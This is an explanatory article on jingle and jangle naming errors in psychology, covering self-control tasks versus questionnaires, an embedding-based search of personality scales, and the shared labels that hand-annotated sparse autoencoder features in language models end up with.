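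They then tried to predict eight outcomes, including binge drinking, smoking, obesity, mental health and income, testing each prediction on people whose data had not been used to make it. The questionnaire factors predicted 10 per cent of the variation on average, with a range of 3 to 29 per cent across outcomes. The task factors predicted 1 per cent on average and never more than 6 per cent.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the questionnaires, because people reported the outcomes themselves. Someone who drinks heavily may conclude that he is impulsive, so his impulsivity score is partly a second report of his drinking. But it's hard to see how this could explain the tasks' poor results.

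Eisenberg and colleagues describe the shared names as jingle fallacies and also conclude that self-regulation is not a coherent construct, partly because different questionnaire factors predicted different outcomes. For example, emotional control was enough to predict mental health, while binge drinking was related to sensitivity to reward and several attitudes to risk. This conclusion is less secure than the split between tasks and questionnaires. In their own analysis, the questionnaire scores for impulsivity and for long-term goals formed neighbouring clusters, which they accepted as a sensible broad grouping under the name "self-control".

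### How much measurement error can explain

Defenders of the tasks can reply that noisy scores correlate weakly with everything. Hedge and colleagues show why this is a particular problem for the Stroop task. It affects everyone in much the same way, which leaves little difference between people to measure. Experimenters value the task because nearly everyone shows the effect, and every attempt to reproduce it in one large replication project succeeded.

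Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people, so it depends on how much people differ as well as on the size of the error. Suppose people's true Stroop scores have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 20. The variances are then 1,600 and 400, so the reliability is 1,600 / (1,600 + 400), or .80. If a second task has the same error but its true scores have a standard deviation of only 20 milliseconds, its reliability is 400 / (400 + 400), or .50. The second task is just as precise in milliseconds, and could be better for an experiment, but it ranks people poorly. Subtracting one response time from another also lowers reliability, because it removes much of the difference between people, such as differences in general speed, and leaves the error.

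Hedge and colleagues tested two groups of students twice, three weeks apart. Reliability was .60 in one group and .66 in the other for the Stroop score, and .36 and .49 for the stop-signal score. For the subscales of an impulsivity questionnaire, reliability ranged from .70 to .89. When Eisenberg's group retested 150 of their participants, reliability averaged .80 for questionnaire scores and .45 for task scores.

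Duckworth and Kern did not correct their correlations for measurement error, because most of the studies lacked the necessary information. Using Eisenberg's averages, the corrected correlation between self-reports and executive function tasks is:

.10 / √(.80 × .45) = .10 / .60 = .17

Measurement error could therefore have hidden some of the relationship, but even the corrected correlation amounts to less than 3 per cent of shared variation. If the questionnaires and tasks measured exactly the same construct, these reliabilities would still allow a raw correlation of .60. A true correlation of .80 would appear as .10 only if the reliability of the tasks were about .02, which would make their scores almost pure noise. The stop-signal task correlated more strongly with self-reports, at .17 in Duckworth and Kern's data. Correcting for the lower of Hedge's two reliabilities raises this to .32,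 which is still far too low for the two to be measuring one construct. Eisenberg's results support the same conclusion without any correction, because combining many noisy task scores into factors produced reliable scores that still predicted very little.

Measurement error explains more of the disagreement among the tasks. Hedge and colleagues found that stop-signal scores correlated .52 with mistakes on the go/no-go task, in which people press a key for most letters and hold back for one. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlation to .90, so these two tasks may well measure the same ability to stop. But stop-signal and Stroop scores correlated -.06, and the correction only changed this to -.11. Since a high score means poor control on both tasks, a common ability should have produced a positive correlation.

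Task scores can be made more precise by using more trials. According to the Beckman Institute's *Beckman researchers advance individual measures of inhibitory control to improve assessment precision* (2025), psychologists who tested nine people over 36 sessions estimated that a precise score takes about 1,000 trials, or roughly an hour, compared with the 40 trials suggested for one widely used test. Nine people are too few to show whether precise scores agree with questionnaires, but a larger study could. If the correction above is about right, even a perfectly reliable task would correlate only about .15 with a questionnaire.

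### What people can do and what they usually do

Another defence is that the correlations are low, but nobody should have expected them to be higher. In *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate*, Wennerhold and Friese (2020) borrow a distinction from the psychology of work between typical performance (how people usually behave) and maximum performance (the best they can do on one occasion). Researchers ask people completing the Self-Control Scale how they "typically are", with items such as "I am lazy", but instruct people doing a Stroop task to be fast and avoid errors.

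On this view, most people can pick an apple over a chocolate bar on a given occasion. They differ in how often they do it, and health or wealth depends on what they do most of the time. Wennerhold and Friese add that a task measures self-control on one occasion and against one kind of impulse, while people answering a questionnaire summarize their behavior across many occasions and impulses. They would therefore expect tasks and questionnaires to correlate weakly even if the tasks were perfectly reliable.

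They offer the distinction between typical and maximum performance as an explanation but do not test it. They acknowledge that the two correlate moderately in other fields. We would therefore still expect a noticeable correlation between questionnaires and tasks, so the distinction can be only part of the explanation.

Repeating the tasks in daily life might bring them closer to typical behaviour. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations of the Stroop and go/no-go tasks* (2024) did this and compared people's scores with their own reports of self-control at the time. The within-person correlations across occasions were never larger than .10. This is discouraging but not conclusive, because Wennerhold and Friese's proposal concerns a person's average over many occasions, which could match a questionnaire even if the momentary fluctuations did not.

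If Wennerhold and Friese's argument is right, it explains the jingle, but "self-control" still names two different attributes. The tasks would measure how well someone can suppress a response, and the questionnaires would measure how often she gives in to temptation, so a score for one could not stand in for the other. The two could still be related, as how fast a person runs is related to how much she runs. However, Wennerhold and Friese cite evidence that people with high questionnaire scores do well largely because of good habits, and not because they suppress impulses as they arise. Such people may seldom need the ability that the tasks measure.

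*Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* (2022) also concludes that poor reliability does not fully explain the gap, and that questionnaires and tasks assess different aspects of control. However, the measures share so little variation that the word "aspects" overstates how closely they are related.

### When findings cross from one measure to the other

The shared name matters most when researchers evaluate attempts to improve self-control. Duckworth and Kern note that questionnaire scores have predicted health, wealth and criminal activity, and that researchers have used executive function tasks to judge whether self-control programmes work. If a programme raises task scores, researchers can then say it improved self-control, and a school might adopt it in the hope of benefits that studies had linked to the questionnaires. The school would be assuming, because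 of the shared name, that the tasks and the questionnaires measure the same thing. Calling a feature in a neural network "deception" might lead people to make a similar unsupported assumption.

Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) ran a trial that shows a limit of this inference, reported in *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains or behavior*. They cited earlier findings that children's cognitive control predicts their later social skills, schoolwork and mental health. They assigned 235 children aged 6 to 13 to one of two versions of a computer game for eight weeks. One group practised holding back when a stop signal appeared, while the other practised responding quickly.

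The children who practised stopping raised their rate of successful stops from 56 to 62 per cent, while the other group's rate fell from 56 to 54. Gains on closely related tasks were still present a year later. But the training did not improve schoolwork, mental health, decision-making, reasoning or creativity. If the researchers had measured only stopping, they could have reported a lasting improvement in "self-control".

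Before the training, children who did better on a combination of control tasks also did slightly better at school, with a correlation of about .17 (calculated from the published statistics). But practising one task did not improve school performance. The trial does not show that self-control in the questionnaire sense is impossible to teach, since the game did not try to change children's everyday habits.

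*A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* suggests that jingles are often easier to deal with than jangles, because researchers can divide a broad construct into more precise ones. They could keep the name "self-control" for the questionnaires and give the task scores a different one. "Executive function" would be a poor choice, because the same paper reports that questionnaires with that name reflect personality traits such as conscientiousness, while the tasks do not.

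The narrower term "inhibition" also has problems. *Miyake Revisited* (2026) describes a battery of nine tasks, three each for inhibition, switching between rules and updating memory. The three inhibition tasks were the Stroop task, a go/no-go task and the antisaccade task, which requires people to look away from something that suddenly appears. They correlated only .07 to .13 with one another, and each correlated most highly with a task from a different group. Although the differences between the correlations were small and the figures are not corrected for measurement error, the results give little support for treating the three scores as measures of a single ability.

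## A search for both errors across 459 personality scales

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched a whole collection of personality scales for both errors at once, whereas psychologists came to doubt "grit" and "self-control" by studying one name at a time. "Taxonomic incommensurability" is the difficulty of comparing theories when researchers connect terms and measures in different ways. They compared the names of two scales and then the meaning of their items. A pair is suspicious if the names are alike and the items are not, or the reverse.

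Wulff and Mata used the International Personality Item Pool, a free public collection of 4,452 questionnaire items in 459 scales. Some scales have compound names, such as "risk-taking/sensation-seeking/thrill-seeking", which reflect how much these constructs overlap. After splitting the compound names, they had 277 labels.

### How the search works

Wulff and Mata used MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers. They first trained it further on 200,000 pairs of personality items, so that the similarity between two items' embeddings would better match how strongly people's answers to them correlate. Whether the correlation was positive or negative didn't matter, so a statement about being cheerful and one about being gloomy should count as similar.

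They embedded every item and averaged the embeddings of the items in each scale to get one embedding per scale. They also embedded the scale labels by themselves. They computed the cosine similarity between every two scales and between every two labels. The 459 scales make 105,111 pairs.

Wulff and Mata then decided how similar two scales must be to count as the same, based on how many constructs the pool might contain. If the scales fell evenly into five constructs, in line with the Big Five, about one pair in five would measure the same construct, and the least similar 80 per cent of pairs would measure different ones. If there were 100 constructs, only about one pair in 100 would measure the same construct, so they treated the most similar 1 per cent as identical. They chose 100 as the upper limit because critics have long complained that psychology has too many constructs, so the true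 number should be well below 277.

In this pool, the 80 per cent point falls at a similarity of .37 for scales and .25 for labels, and the 99 per cent point at .64 for scales and .50 for labels. The search leaves anything in between undecided:

| | Content below .37 | Content from .37 to .64 | Content above .64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels above .50** | Jingle candidate | Undecided | Names and content agree |
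| **Labels from .25 to .50** | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| **Labels below .25** | Names and content agree | Undecided | Jangle candidate |

The search produced 340 jingle candidates and 164 jangle candidates, together about one pair in 200. Roughly 1,050 pairs of scales have a content similarity above .64. With randomly assigned labels, about 80 per cent of those pairs, or 840, would have had dissimilar names. Only 164 did, so the names in the pool are a fairly good guide to the content of the items.

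### What the candidates look like

Two scales named "orderliness" are a clear jingle candidate. One comes from the pool's version of the Six Factor Personality Questionnaire and is about cleanliness, with items such as "leave a mess in my room". The other comes from its version of the Hogan Personality Inventory and is about tradition, with items such as "dislike routine". Their content similarity is only .30. Someone who keeps a spotless house and likes surprises would score high on the first and low on the second.

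The usual definition of jingle requires a shared name, but only 5.9 per cent of the jingle candidates, about 20 pairs, have the same construct name in two inventories. The rest have names that are close in meaning. "Friendliness" and "amiability", for example, have a label similarity of .66, but one scale's items are about irritability ("am often in a bad mood") and the other's are about sociability ("warm up quickly to others"). The pair is still worth checking because a reader could easily take the names for synonyms.

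The jangle candidates include a scale named "happiness" and one named "forcefulness", which comes from the pool's version of the California Psychological Inventory. The happiness scale includes "feel comfortable with myself" and "am filled with doubts about things". The forcefulness scale includes "am very pleased with myself" and "am afraid that I will do the wrong thing". Both sets of items are about self-confidence, which neither name conveys, so calling both scales "happiness" would remove the jangle but still mislead readers.

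"Neuroticism" (40 pairs) and "emotional stability" (23) are the most common names among the jangle candidates. Psychologists use these names for opposite ends of one trait, and the search ignores direction. Any candidates that pair a neuroticism scale with an emotional stability scale have different names because their scores run in opposite directions, which few psychologists would find confusing.

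Ambiguous labels may create other false alarms. Wulff and Mata acknowledge that words such as "warmth" and "organization" have everyday meanings unrelated to personality. "Security" appears in 17 jangle candidates, and outside psychology the word often refers to locks and passwords, which could make its embedding less similar to that of "emotional stability". Wulff and Mata tried putting each label in a sentence about personality constructs, but this did not bring the labels' embeddings closer to those of their scales. Definitions from a psychological dictionary covered only 135 of the 277 labels.

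### Why fewer labels do not remove both errors

If all 459 scales had the same name, there could be no jangle, but about 84,000 pairs, the 80 per cent with dissimilar content, would become jingle candidates. Giving each scale a name unrelated to all the others would rule out jingle and make jangle candidates of all the roughly 1,050 pairs with nearly identical content. Any realistic set of names lies between these extremes, and coarser labels generally reduce jangle but increase jingle.

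Avoiding both errors can be difficult even with only three scales. Suppose one asks about tidying, another about planning, and a third about both. The mixed scale might have a similarity of .80 with each of the others, while the tidying and planning scales have a similarity of only .30. Giving all three the same name creates a jingle between tidying and planning. If the mixed scale shares a name with the tidying scale and the planning scale has an unrelated name, the mixed and planning scales form a jangle. Three unrelated names produce two jangles. Choosing names that are related but not synonymous, with name similarities between .25 and .50, avoids both errors.

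Wulff and Mata used a computer to look for a better set of names. A clustering program started with each scale in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups that were easiest to combine without making the result too varied. They stopped the merging at different numbers of groups, and each time another program matched the groups to existing labels to make names and content as similar as possible. They then counted the candidate jingle and jangle fallacies again.

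| | Jingle candidates | Jangle candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original names (277 labels)** | 340 | 164 | 504 |
| **150 labels** | 136 | 18 | 154 |
| **68 labels** | 215 | 13 | 228 |

The total number of jingle and jangle candidates was lowest with 150 labels. Wulff and Mata preferred the version with 68 because it needs less than half as many names and adds only 74 candidates. That reduction removes five jangle candidates but creates 79 jingle candidates, which is a poor trade if the two errors matter equally.

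The published article is inconsistent about the starting total. The 340 and 164 candidates add up to 504, the figure Yanitski and Westbury repeat, but a later passage gives 540. The article also reports that the 68-label version produced 58 per cent fewer candidates, which is correct only if the search started from 540. Starting from 504, the reduction is 55 per cent. In the jangle results, the article describes 40 candidates as 38.4 per cent of the total, which would be right if the total were 104, but 40 is 24 per cent of 164. These slips don't affect the overall pattern.

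A more serious weakness is that Wulff and Mata used the same embeddings to group the scales, choose the labels and count the remaining errors. Labels chosen for their similarity to the scales will almost inevitably score well when the same similarities determine the score. Even so, 84 of the 459 scales ended up with a label outside the five that fitted them best, down from 215 with the original labels. Wulff and Mata did not test whether the new labels help people predict behaviour or choose a measure.

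Four other clustering methods gave broadly similar results, except one, which merges two groups as soon as any member of one is close to any member of the other. That method tends to build long chains, like the one from tidying to planning, and mainly reduced jangle. Wulff and Mata also found the trade-off in a second, broader collection of measures.

### How far to trust the candidates

In many of the jangle candidate pairs, the two scales share items. On average, they share 3.8 items out of a possible 9.7. The pool's "conscientiousness" scale from a Big Five inventory and its "organization" scale from the Jackson Personality Inventory share seven items, including "follow a schedule".

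A small calculation shows how much shared items can matter. If all the item embeddings have the same length and the two scales are equally coherent, their similarity is:

similarity of two scales = average cosine between the scales / average cosine within a scale

The average within a scale includes each item's cosine of 1 with itself. Suppose two scales have ten items each, with cosines of .40 between different items in the same scale and .20 between items in different scales. The average within a scale is then .46, so the similarity of the scales is .20 / .46, or .43, which is not far above the cut-off for different constructs. If four of the ten items instead appear in both scales, the average between the scales rises to .352 and their similarity to .77. This is well above the cut-off for identical constructs, although the cosines between the six remaining items in one scale and the six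 in the other are still .20.

A jangle candidate can be genuine even if its two scales share items, since scales with some of the same questions but different names are a fair example of jangle. But anyone could find such pairs without a language model, by comparing lists of items. Of the 164 jangle candidates, only seven share no items, 75 share one to three, and 82 share four or more. Wulff and Mata reply that item overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the search did not flag another 3,785 pairs that share one to three items.

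The cut-offs are also open to question. Wulff and Mata call them arbitrary but principled, and *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) accepts that some of their results look sensible but calls the thresholds "largely arbitrary". Because the upper cut-off is a percentage, the search would treat the closest 1 per cent of pairs as identical even in a pool without duplicates. The percentages are also based on the assumption that every construct has the same number of scales. If one construct accounted for a fifth of the scales and 99 others shared the rest equally, nearly 5 per cent of pairs would measure the same construct, although there would still be 100 constructs. Wulff and Mata report that the number of candidates changes with the cut-offs but the ratio of jingle to jangle stays similar, so the 2:1 ratio is a more robust result than the total of 504.

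They also compared the embeddings with people's answers, using five datasets from between 15,000 and 546,000 Americans. When the model had seen the items in training, its similarities correlated .92 with the strength of the real correlations between scales. For items it had not seen, this fell to .63, so the predictions accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in that strength. These predictions were wrong by .12 to .14 on average.

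The two content cut-offs are .27 apart, so a typical error would not make different constructs look identical. But a search through 105,111 pairs for extreme mismatches will also pick up pairs on which the model made unusually large errors, so the candidates probably contain more mistakes than the average error suggests.

Better models may reduce the problem. Yanitski and Westbury describe a model by Hommel and Arslan whose predicted correlations for new scales correlated .84 with the real ones, after an adjustment for sampling error. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* suggests that human readers would not necessarily do better.

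### The objection that it is all wording

Even if a model could predict people's answers perfectly, it would be unclear what that proved. *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014) gives the example of someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true and will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way. The correlation between those answers reveals nothing about personality. The paper argues that many questionnaire items are linked in the same way, but more loosely. A person who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job", because the statements mean similar things.

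Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024), in *Measuring the menu, not the food*, reviewed studies that predicted questionnaire answers from the text of the items alone. They concluded that relations between variables are often semantic rather than empirical, so researchers could have worked them out before collecting any answers. *What are we really measuring?* calls this the "semantic confound" and says it partly causes jingle and jangle.

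If wording shapes people's answers in this way, an embedding and a factor analysis could agree because both reflect the wording, so neither would independently confirm the other. The model in this search is even less independent, because Wulff and Mata trained it on people's answers.

*What are we really measuring?* suggests treating a scale as suspect if a model trained only on how words occur together can reproduce at least 80 per cent of the variation in responses. This is a rule of thumb, and none of the search results test it directly. The .63 correlation means the model accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in correlations between scales, not in responses, and the model had learned from answers to other items. Still, the figure gives little reason to think that wording determines everything.

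The objection weakens the jangle candidates less than the jingle candidates. If the "happiness" and "forcefulness" scales contain nearly the same questions in different words, they are duplicates as questionnaires, whatever causes people's answers. A researcher who gives people both will learn little from the second. But people's answers to items that differ in meaning can still be correlated. *SEMbeddings* (2025) points out that language models cannot directly detect causes outside language, such as shared genes or circumstances. The messy room and the dislike of routine could have such a cause, in which case scores on the two "orderliness" scales might correlate more strongly than their wording suggests.

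Some evidence supports this asymmetry. Yanitski and Westbury describe a test that compared the wording of a questionnaire about character strengths with the answers of 31,697 people. Every proposed factor structure that fitted the similarities in wording also fitted the answers, but so did about half of those that didn't fit the wording. Similarity in wording was thus a more reliable guide to which items belonged together than to which didn't. Two thirds of the candidates in the personality pool are jingle candidates, so most candidates rest on differences in wording, the weaker evidence.

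Giving both "orderliness" scales to the same people would show whether the answers differ as much as the wording does, but finding out what the scales measure requires evidence other than questionnaire answers. *What are we really measuring?* gives the example of a widely used scale for experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant feelings. Scores on it correlate highly with questionnaires about distress but only modestly with behavioural measures of avoidance.

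An embedding search would miss a mismatch of that kind, just as it would miss the gap between self-control questionnaires and the Stroop task, because a task has no items to embed. In their later essay, Wulff and Mata acknowledge that the method has so far covered mostly text-based measures, which are a small part of psychological measurement. They also warn against merging constructs just because they sound alike. For example, how stressed a person feels and how much cortisol, a stress hormone, the body releases are closely related in meaning, but a theory may need to distinguish them.

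### How many constructs psychology has

The 459 personality scales are a small pool compared with psychology as a whole. *A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, based on two combined databases that the American Psychological Association has used to track the literature for 30 years. Thousands of new constructs and measures appear each year.

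The database has almost nine constructs for every ten measures, compared with six labels for every ten scales in the personality pool. Many new measures apparently introduce a new construct. However, we can't tell from a count of constructs how many distinct attributes psychologists have studied, and 38,000 is too high if even a modest share of the names are jangles.

It could also be too low in places, because one name can refer to several constructs. In *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale", 11 called "self-efficacy scale" and 19 called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire".

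Elson and colleagues also tracked whether researchers were settling on particular measures. They used normalised entropy, which is 100 per cent when researchers use all the available measures equally often and approaches 0 as they concentrate on a few. With four measures and 100 papers, the value is 100 per cent if each measure appears in 25 papers, and 12 per cent if one appears in 97 and the others in one each. Elson and colleagues found that the literature remained about equally fragmented over time, and Anvari and colleagues later found that fragmentation was increasing.

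With 43,000 measures there are more than 900 million pairs. Nobody could compare them all by giving people questionnaires, which is the best argument for an automated search despite its errors. The cut-offs would need rethinking, though, because treating the closest 1 per cent as identical would yield over nine million pairs.

### The dispute over pruning

In *Read my lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) call for a moratorium on new constructs in their own field, industrial and organizational psychology, which studies people at work. The moratorium would last until journals require stronger proof that a construct is new. The number of constructs in the field has more than doubled since 2013, and the field has been the most fragmented of five branches of psychology for over 20 years.

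Bowling and colleagues' main example is aggression at work. Until the late 1990s, researchers mostly studied one construct, interpersonal conflict. Over the following decade they added incivility, abusive supervision, social undermining and ostracism. Measures of several of these constructs include items about social isolation. Bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict also have similar correlations with job satisfaction and well-being. Bowling and colleagues concede that the new names also brought progress. The term "abusive supervision", for instance, led researchers to ask whether aggression from a boss has different effects than aggression from a colleague.

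They also argue that experts draw distinctions that employees don't. One leadership questionnaire asks whether a supervisor considers the moral consequences of decisions, another whether she holds employees to high ethical standards, and a third whether she sets an ethical example. Each questionnaire belongs to a different theory of leadership, but most employees probably answer all three from a general impression of how ethical the supervisor is.

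A search based on wording could easily miss a jangle like this one, because the items differ in meaning. Bowling and colleagues believe this kind of jangle is more common, since researchers are good with words and their definitions seldom overlap, while the scores often do. But a high correlation between two questionnaires doesn't prove that they measure the same construct, because people's general habits of answering can make separate constructs look alike.

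Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) defend the variety of psychological measures in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, a reply to proposals by Elson and colleagues for standardising them. They argue that a questionnaire may need changes to suit another language or age group, and that a finding is more convincing if it holds up with several measures. Their best example is general mental ability, for which psychologists have produced an exceptional number of tests. Scores on these tests agree so well that psychologists are confident the tests measure a single common construct.

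This is mostly an argument for having many measures, whereas Bowling and colleagues want fewer constructs. Psychologists could have both, as they do with general mental ability, which is one construct with many measures. Bowling and colleagues themselves want anyone proposing a new construct to test it with several measures where possible.

The two groups disagree more about competing theories. Iliescu and colleagues think psychopathy needs several measures because researchers have several theories of what it is. But if those measures capture different constructs, using one name for all of them risks the jingle fallacy. Adding the name of the theory to each label would keep the different measures without suggesting that their scores are interchangeable.

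*Beyond redundancy* accepts that some names are unnecessary. One scale for "work passion" contains the item "My work is a passion for me", and a scale for "love of the job" has an item with almost the same meaning. But it argues that reducing the number of constructs is the wrong goal, because broad names cause confusion too. "Organizational citizenship behavior", for example, covers both helping a colleague with a difficult task and speaking up against how an organisation does things. These may have different causes, which researchers will not discover by reducing the number of names.

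The results from the personality pool partly support each side. Cutting the labels from 277 to 150 reduced both kinds of candidate, which suggests that many of the names were unnecessary. Cutting them further to 68 left 92 per cent fewer jangle candidates than at the start but only 37 per cent fewer jingle candidates. Heavy pruning would therefore mainly reduce jangle, the error that already gets more attention. Because the same embeddings were used to choose and evaluate the new labels, moderate pruning should be tested on real answers before the 459 scales are renamed.

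Even with good data, psychologists may not agree on which names to keep. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* observes that research rarely identifies a single best construct, because each rival usually has some evidence in its favour. Wulff and Mata add that language models inherit biases from their training data, so their output is not neutral, and that different research communities can have legitimate reasons for using different constructs. They want experts to use the models to inform their debates rather than to settle them.

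Researchers also have little incentive to remove a name. Introducing a construct in a paper can bring thousands of citations, while showing that two constructs are the same may offend the colleagues who named them. SIOP's *June 2026 IOP Issue Now Available* (2026) lists several replies to Bowling and colleagues, including one that blames journals and the publishing industry for helping constructs multiply. Reviewers pointed out the overlap among workplace aggression constructs more than a decade ago, when the statistical tools for sorting them out were already available, but researchers have done little about it since.

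## One label on 101 network features

Psychologists named the 459 scales in the personality pool themselves. A sparse autoencoder typically extracts between 16,384 and 262,144 features from a language model, according to *DECODE* (2026), and another language model usually labels them. Many features can end up with the same label, whether a person or a model writes it. Researchers labeled one set of 722 features by hand and gave 101 of them the label "plural nouns".

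### How a language model writes a label

Automated labelling began with individual neurons. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2, and write a short description of the pattern. Bricken and colleagues, among others, extended the method to the features of sparse autoencoders.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, turned automatic feature labelling into a cheap, open-source procedure. They ran a language model on 10 million tokens (words or word fragments) and recorded where each feature fired (had a strength above zero). For each feature, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens and marked the tokens on which it fired. Another language model read the passages and wrote the label. One feature fired on "will return to", "want to quickly circle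 back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

The label depends on which passages the model is given. If it gets only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, it tends to produce a concise label that doesn't fit the weaker cases. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths can lead to a label so broad that it is hardly informative.

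The procedure has changed little since. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the model reads a few documents from across the feature's range and writes a label of 10 to 20 tokens. *SAGE* (2025) instead has an AI agent propose several labels for a feature, test each one, and revise them. *DECODE* collects labels from three different models, because models often write contradictory labels for the same feature.

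### Scoring the label

Bills and colleagues scored a label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation at every token, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. This takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues introduced a simpler test called detection scoring. A language model judge receives the label and a mix of passages, some where the feature fires at least once and some where it never fires, and has to tell them apart. One common version of the score is the probability that the judge ranks a random passage where the feature fires above a random passage where it doesn't. The score is .50 for guessing and 1.00 for perfect sorting.

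Detection scores are less informative about a single feature than one might expect. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The scores had a reliability of .82 in one model and .93 in the other when they reworded the labels, but only .18 and .07 when they drew a new random set of passages. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Part of the reason may be that features, like people on the Stroop task, differ too little for their scores to rank them. Detection was still the most stable of the four scores in the study.

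### The features that share a label

Two features could have the same label even if every label were accurate. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this descriptive collision. It measures this in labels that Marks, Rager and colleagues wrote by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). The labels describe features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

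The 722 features had 235 distinct labels, so each label covered 3.07 features on average. Of these labels, 129 belonged to a single feature. The other 106 covered the remaining 593 features, which is 82.1 per cent of the total. Here are five of the most common labels, and "she" for comparison:

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| **plural nouns** | 101 | 18 |
| **plural animate nouns** | 36 | 15 |
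| **promotes singular verbs** | 25 | 6 |
| **plural NPs (noun phrases)** | 19 | 7 |
| **plural inanimate nouns** | 19 | 9 |
| **"she"** | 10 | 1 |

A language model processes text in successive layers, each with several components. A site is one component of one layer, and Marks and colleagues used a separate autoencoder for each site. McCann writes that the label "plural nouns" appears in 18 layers, but his table counts sites, so the number of layers is probably smaller.

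Features in different layers may respond to the same thing, although McCann argues that they must be distinct mechanisms because each belongs to its own dictionary. For example, if an early layer detects a plural noun, the model has to pass that information on for a later layer to select the verb. The label "plural nouns" would then be accurate at every layer.

This explanation can't account for all 101 features. They average more than five per site, and all ten "she" features are at a single site. In notes on some of the labels, Marks and colleagues also describe various "plural nouns" features as firing in "algebra contexts", in scientific contexts or in several languages, and others as making the model more likely to write "are" or "were". So at least some of these features do different things despite sharing a label.

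### How much a label leaves open

The figure of 82.1 per cent does not distinguish between a label on two features and a label on 101. McCann therefore also measured, in bits, how far a label narrows down which feature it refers to. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so picking out one of eight features takes three bits.

Suppose eight features have three labels, one used four times and the others twice each. Someone who knows only that a feature has the first label must still choose among four, which takes two bits. For the other two labels, one bit remains. Half of the features have the first label and a quarter have each of the others, so the average is:

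bits left open = (4/8 × 2) + (2/8 × 1) + (2/8 × 1) = 1.5

The labels supply the other 1.5 of the three bits. A label that covers n of N features adds (n/N) × log₂ n to the average number of bits still needed to identify a feature.

Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70 per cent. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The label "Plural nouns", shared by 101 features, accounts for 0.93 of those remaining bits.

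However, the measure counts every difference in wording as information. Serial numbers would supply all 9.50 bits without describing any feature. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" together cover 41 features and seem to mean much the same thing, but McCann counts them as three labels. Merging them would make the result look worse, although it might remove a jangle. The number of bits is useful only with evidence that the labels are accurate.

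### Why there are so many plurals

Marks and colleagues mainly studied how a model chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees". They labelled the features that most influenced this choice, so naturally many concern plural nouns. The other features came from a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography, and from two further tasks, one of which was continuing a numbered sequence.

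For Gemma, they published circuits (sets of features that together produce a behaviour) only for verb agreement and for the classifier, whose circuit had 46 features. If the collection contains only features from those circuits, at least 424 of its 470 Gemma features, or 90 per cent, came from the work on verb agreement.

McCann's list of the 15 most common labels allows an estimate of how much the emphasis on verbs affects the results. Thirteen of these labels concern singular or plural forms, and they cover 307 features. Without those features, 415 remain, and the remaining uncertainty falls from 2.85 bits to about 1.2. The emphasis on verbs therefore explains much of the ambiguity, but 286 of the 415 features (69 per cent) still share a label. Some of the rarer labels probably concern plurals too, so the estimate doesn't remove the whole effect.

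It is hard to predict how often features in a random sample would share a label. They would be more varied, which should reduce sharing, but whole dictionaries are far larger than this collection. The Gemma autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used have 16,384 features for each of three components in 26 layers, about 1.28 million in total, so labelling all of them would create many more opportunities for a label to recur.

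Other people might also have chosen different labels. When Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe features, the researchers often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

Pooling the two models, whose features nobody would confuse with each other, adds only .1 to .2 bits to the uncertainty the labels leave. The labels supply 61.8 per cent of the bits needed to identify a feature within Gemma and 80.9 per cent within Pythia. From these percentages, someone who knew which model a feature came from would still lack about 2.7 bits. McCann doesn't report how the 101 "plural nouns" features divide between the models, but at least 51 must come from one model.

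The total of 722 also does not match McCann's counts of 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which add up to 747. He mentions removing one duplicate but does not explain the other 24 missing entries. If all 25 were separate features, the share with a common label would be between 79 and 86 per cent, depending on their labels, so the discrepancy hardly affects the main result.

### Labels written by language models

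McCann did not count shared labels among those written by machines, and nobody else appears to have published a comparable count. He expects the problem to be worse for these labels, because automated systems work from fewer examples of each feature and use a narrower range of descriptions than experts do.

The length of machine-written labels suggests that they will seldom match word for word, even if they mean the same thing. The hand-written labels average three words, which McCann considers typical of automated labelling too, but the typical machine-written label now has 10 to 20 tokens. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, describes one Gemma 2 2B feature as "words and phrases related to duplicates and uniqueness in data".

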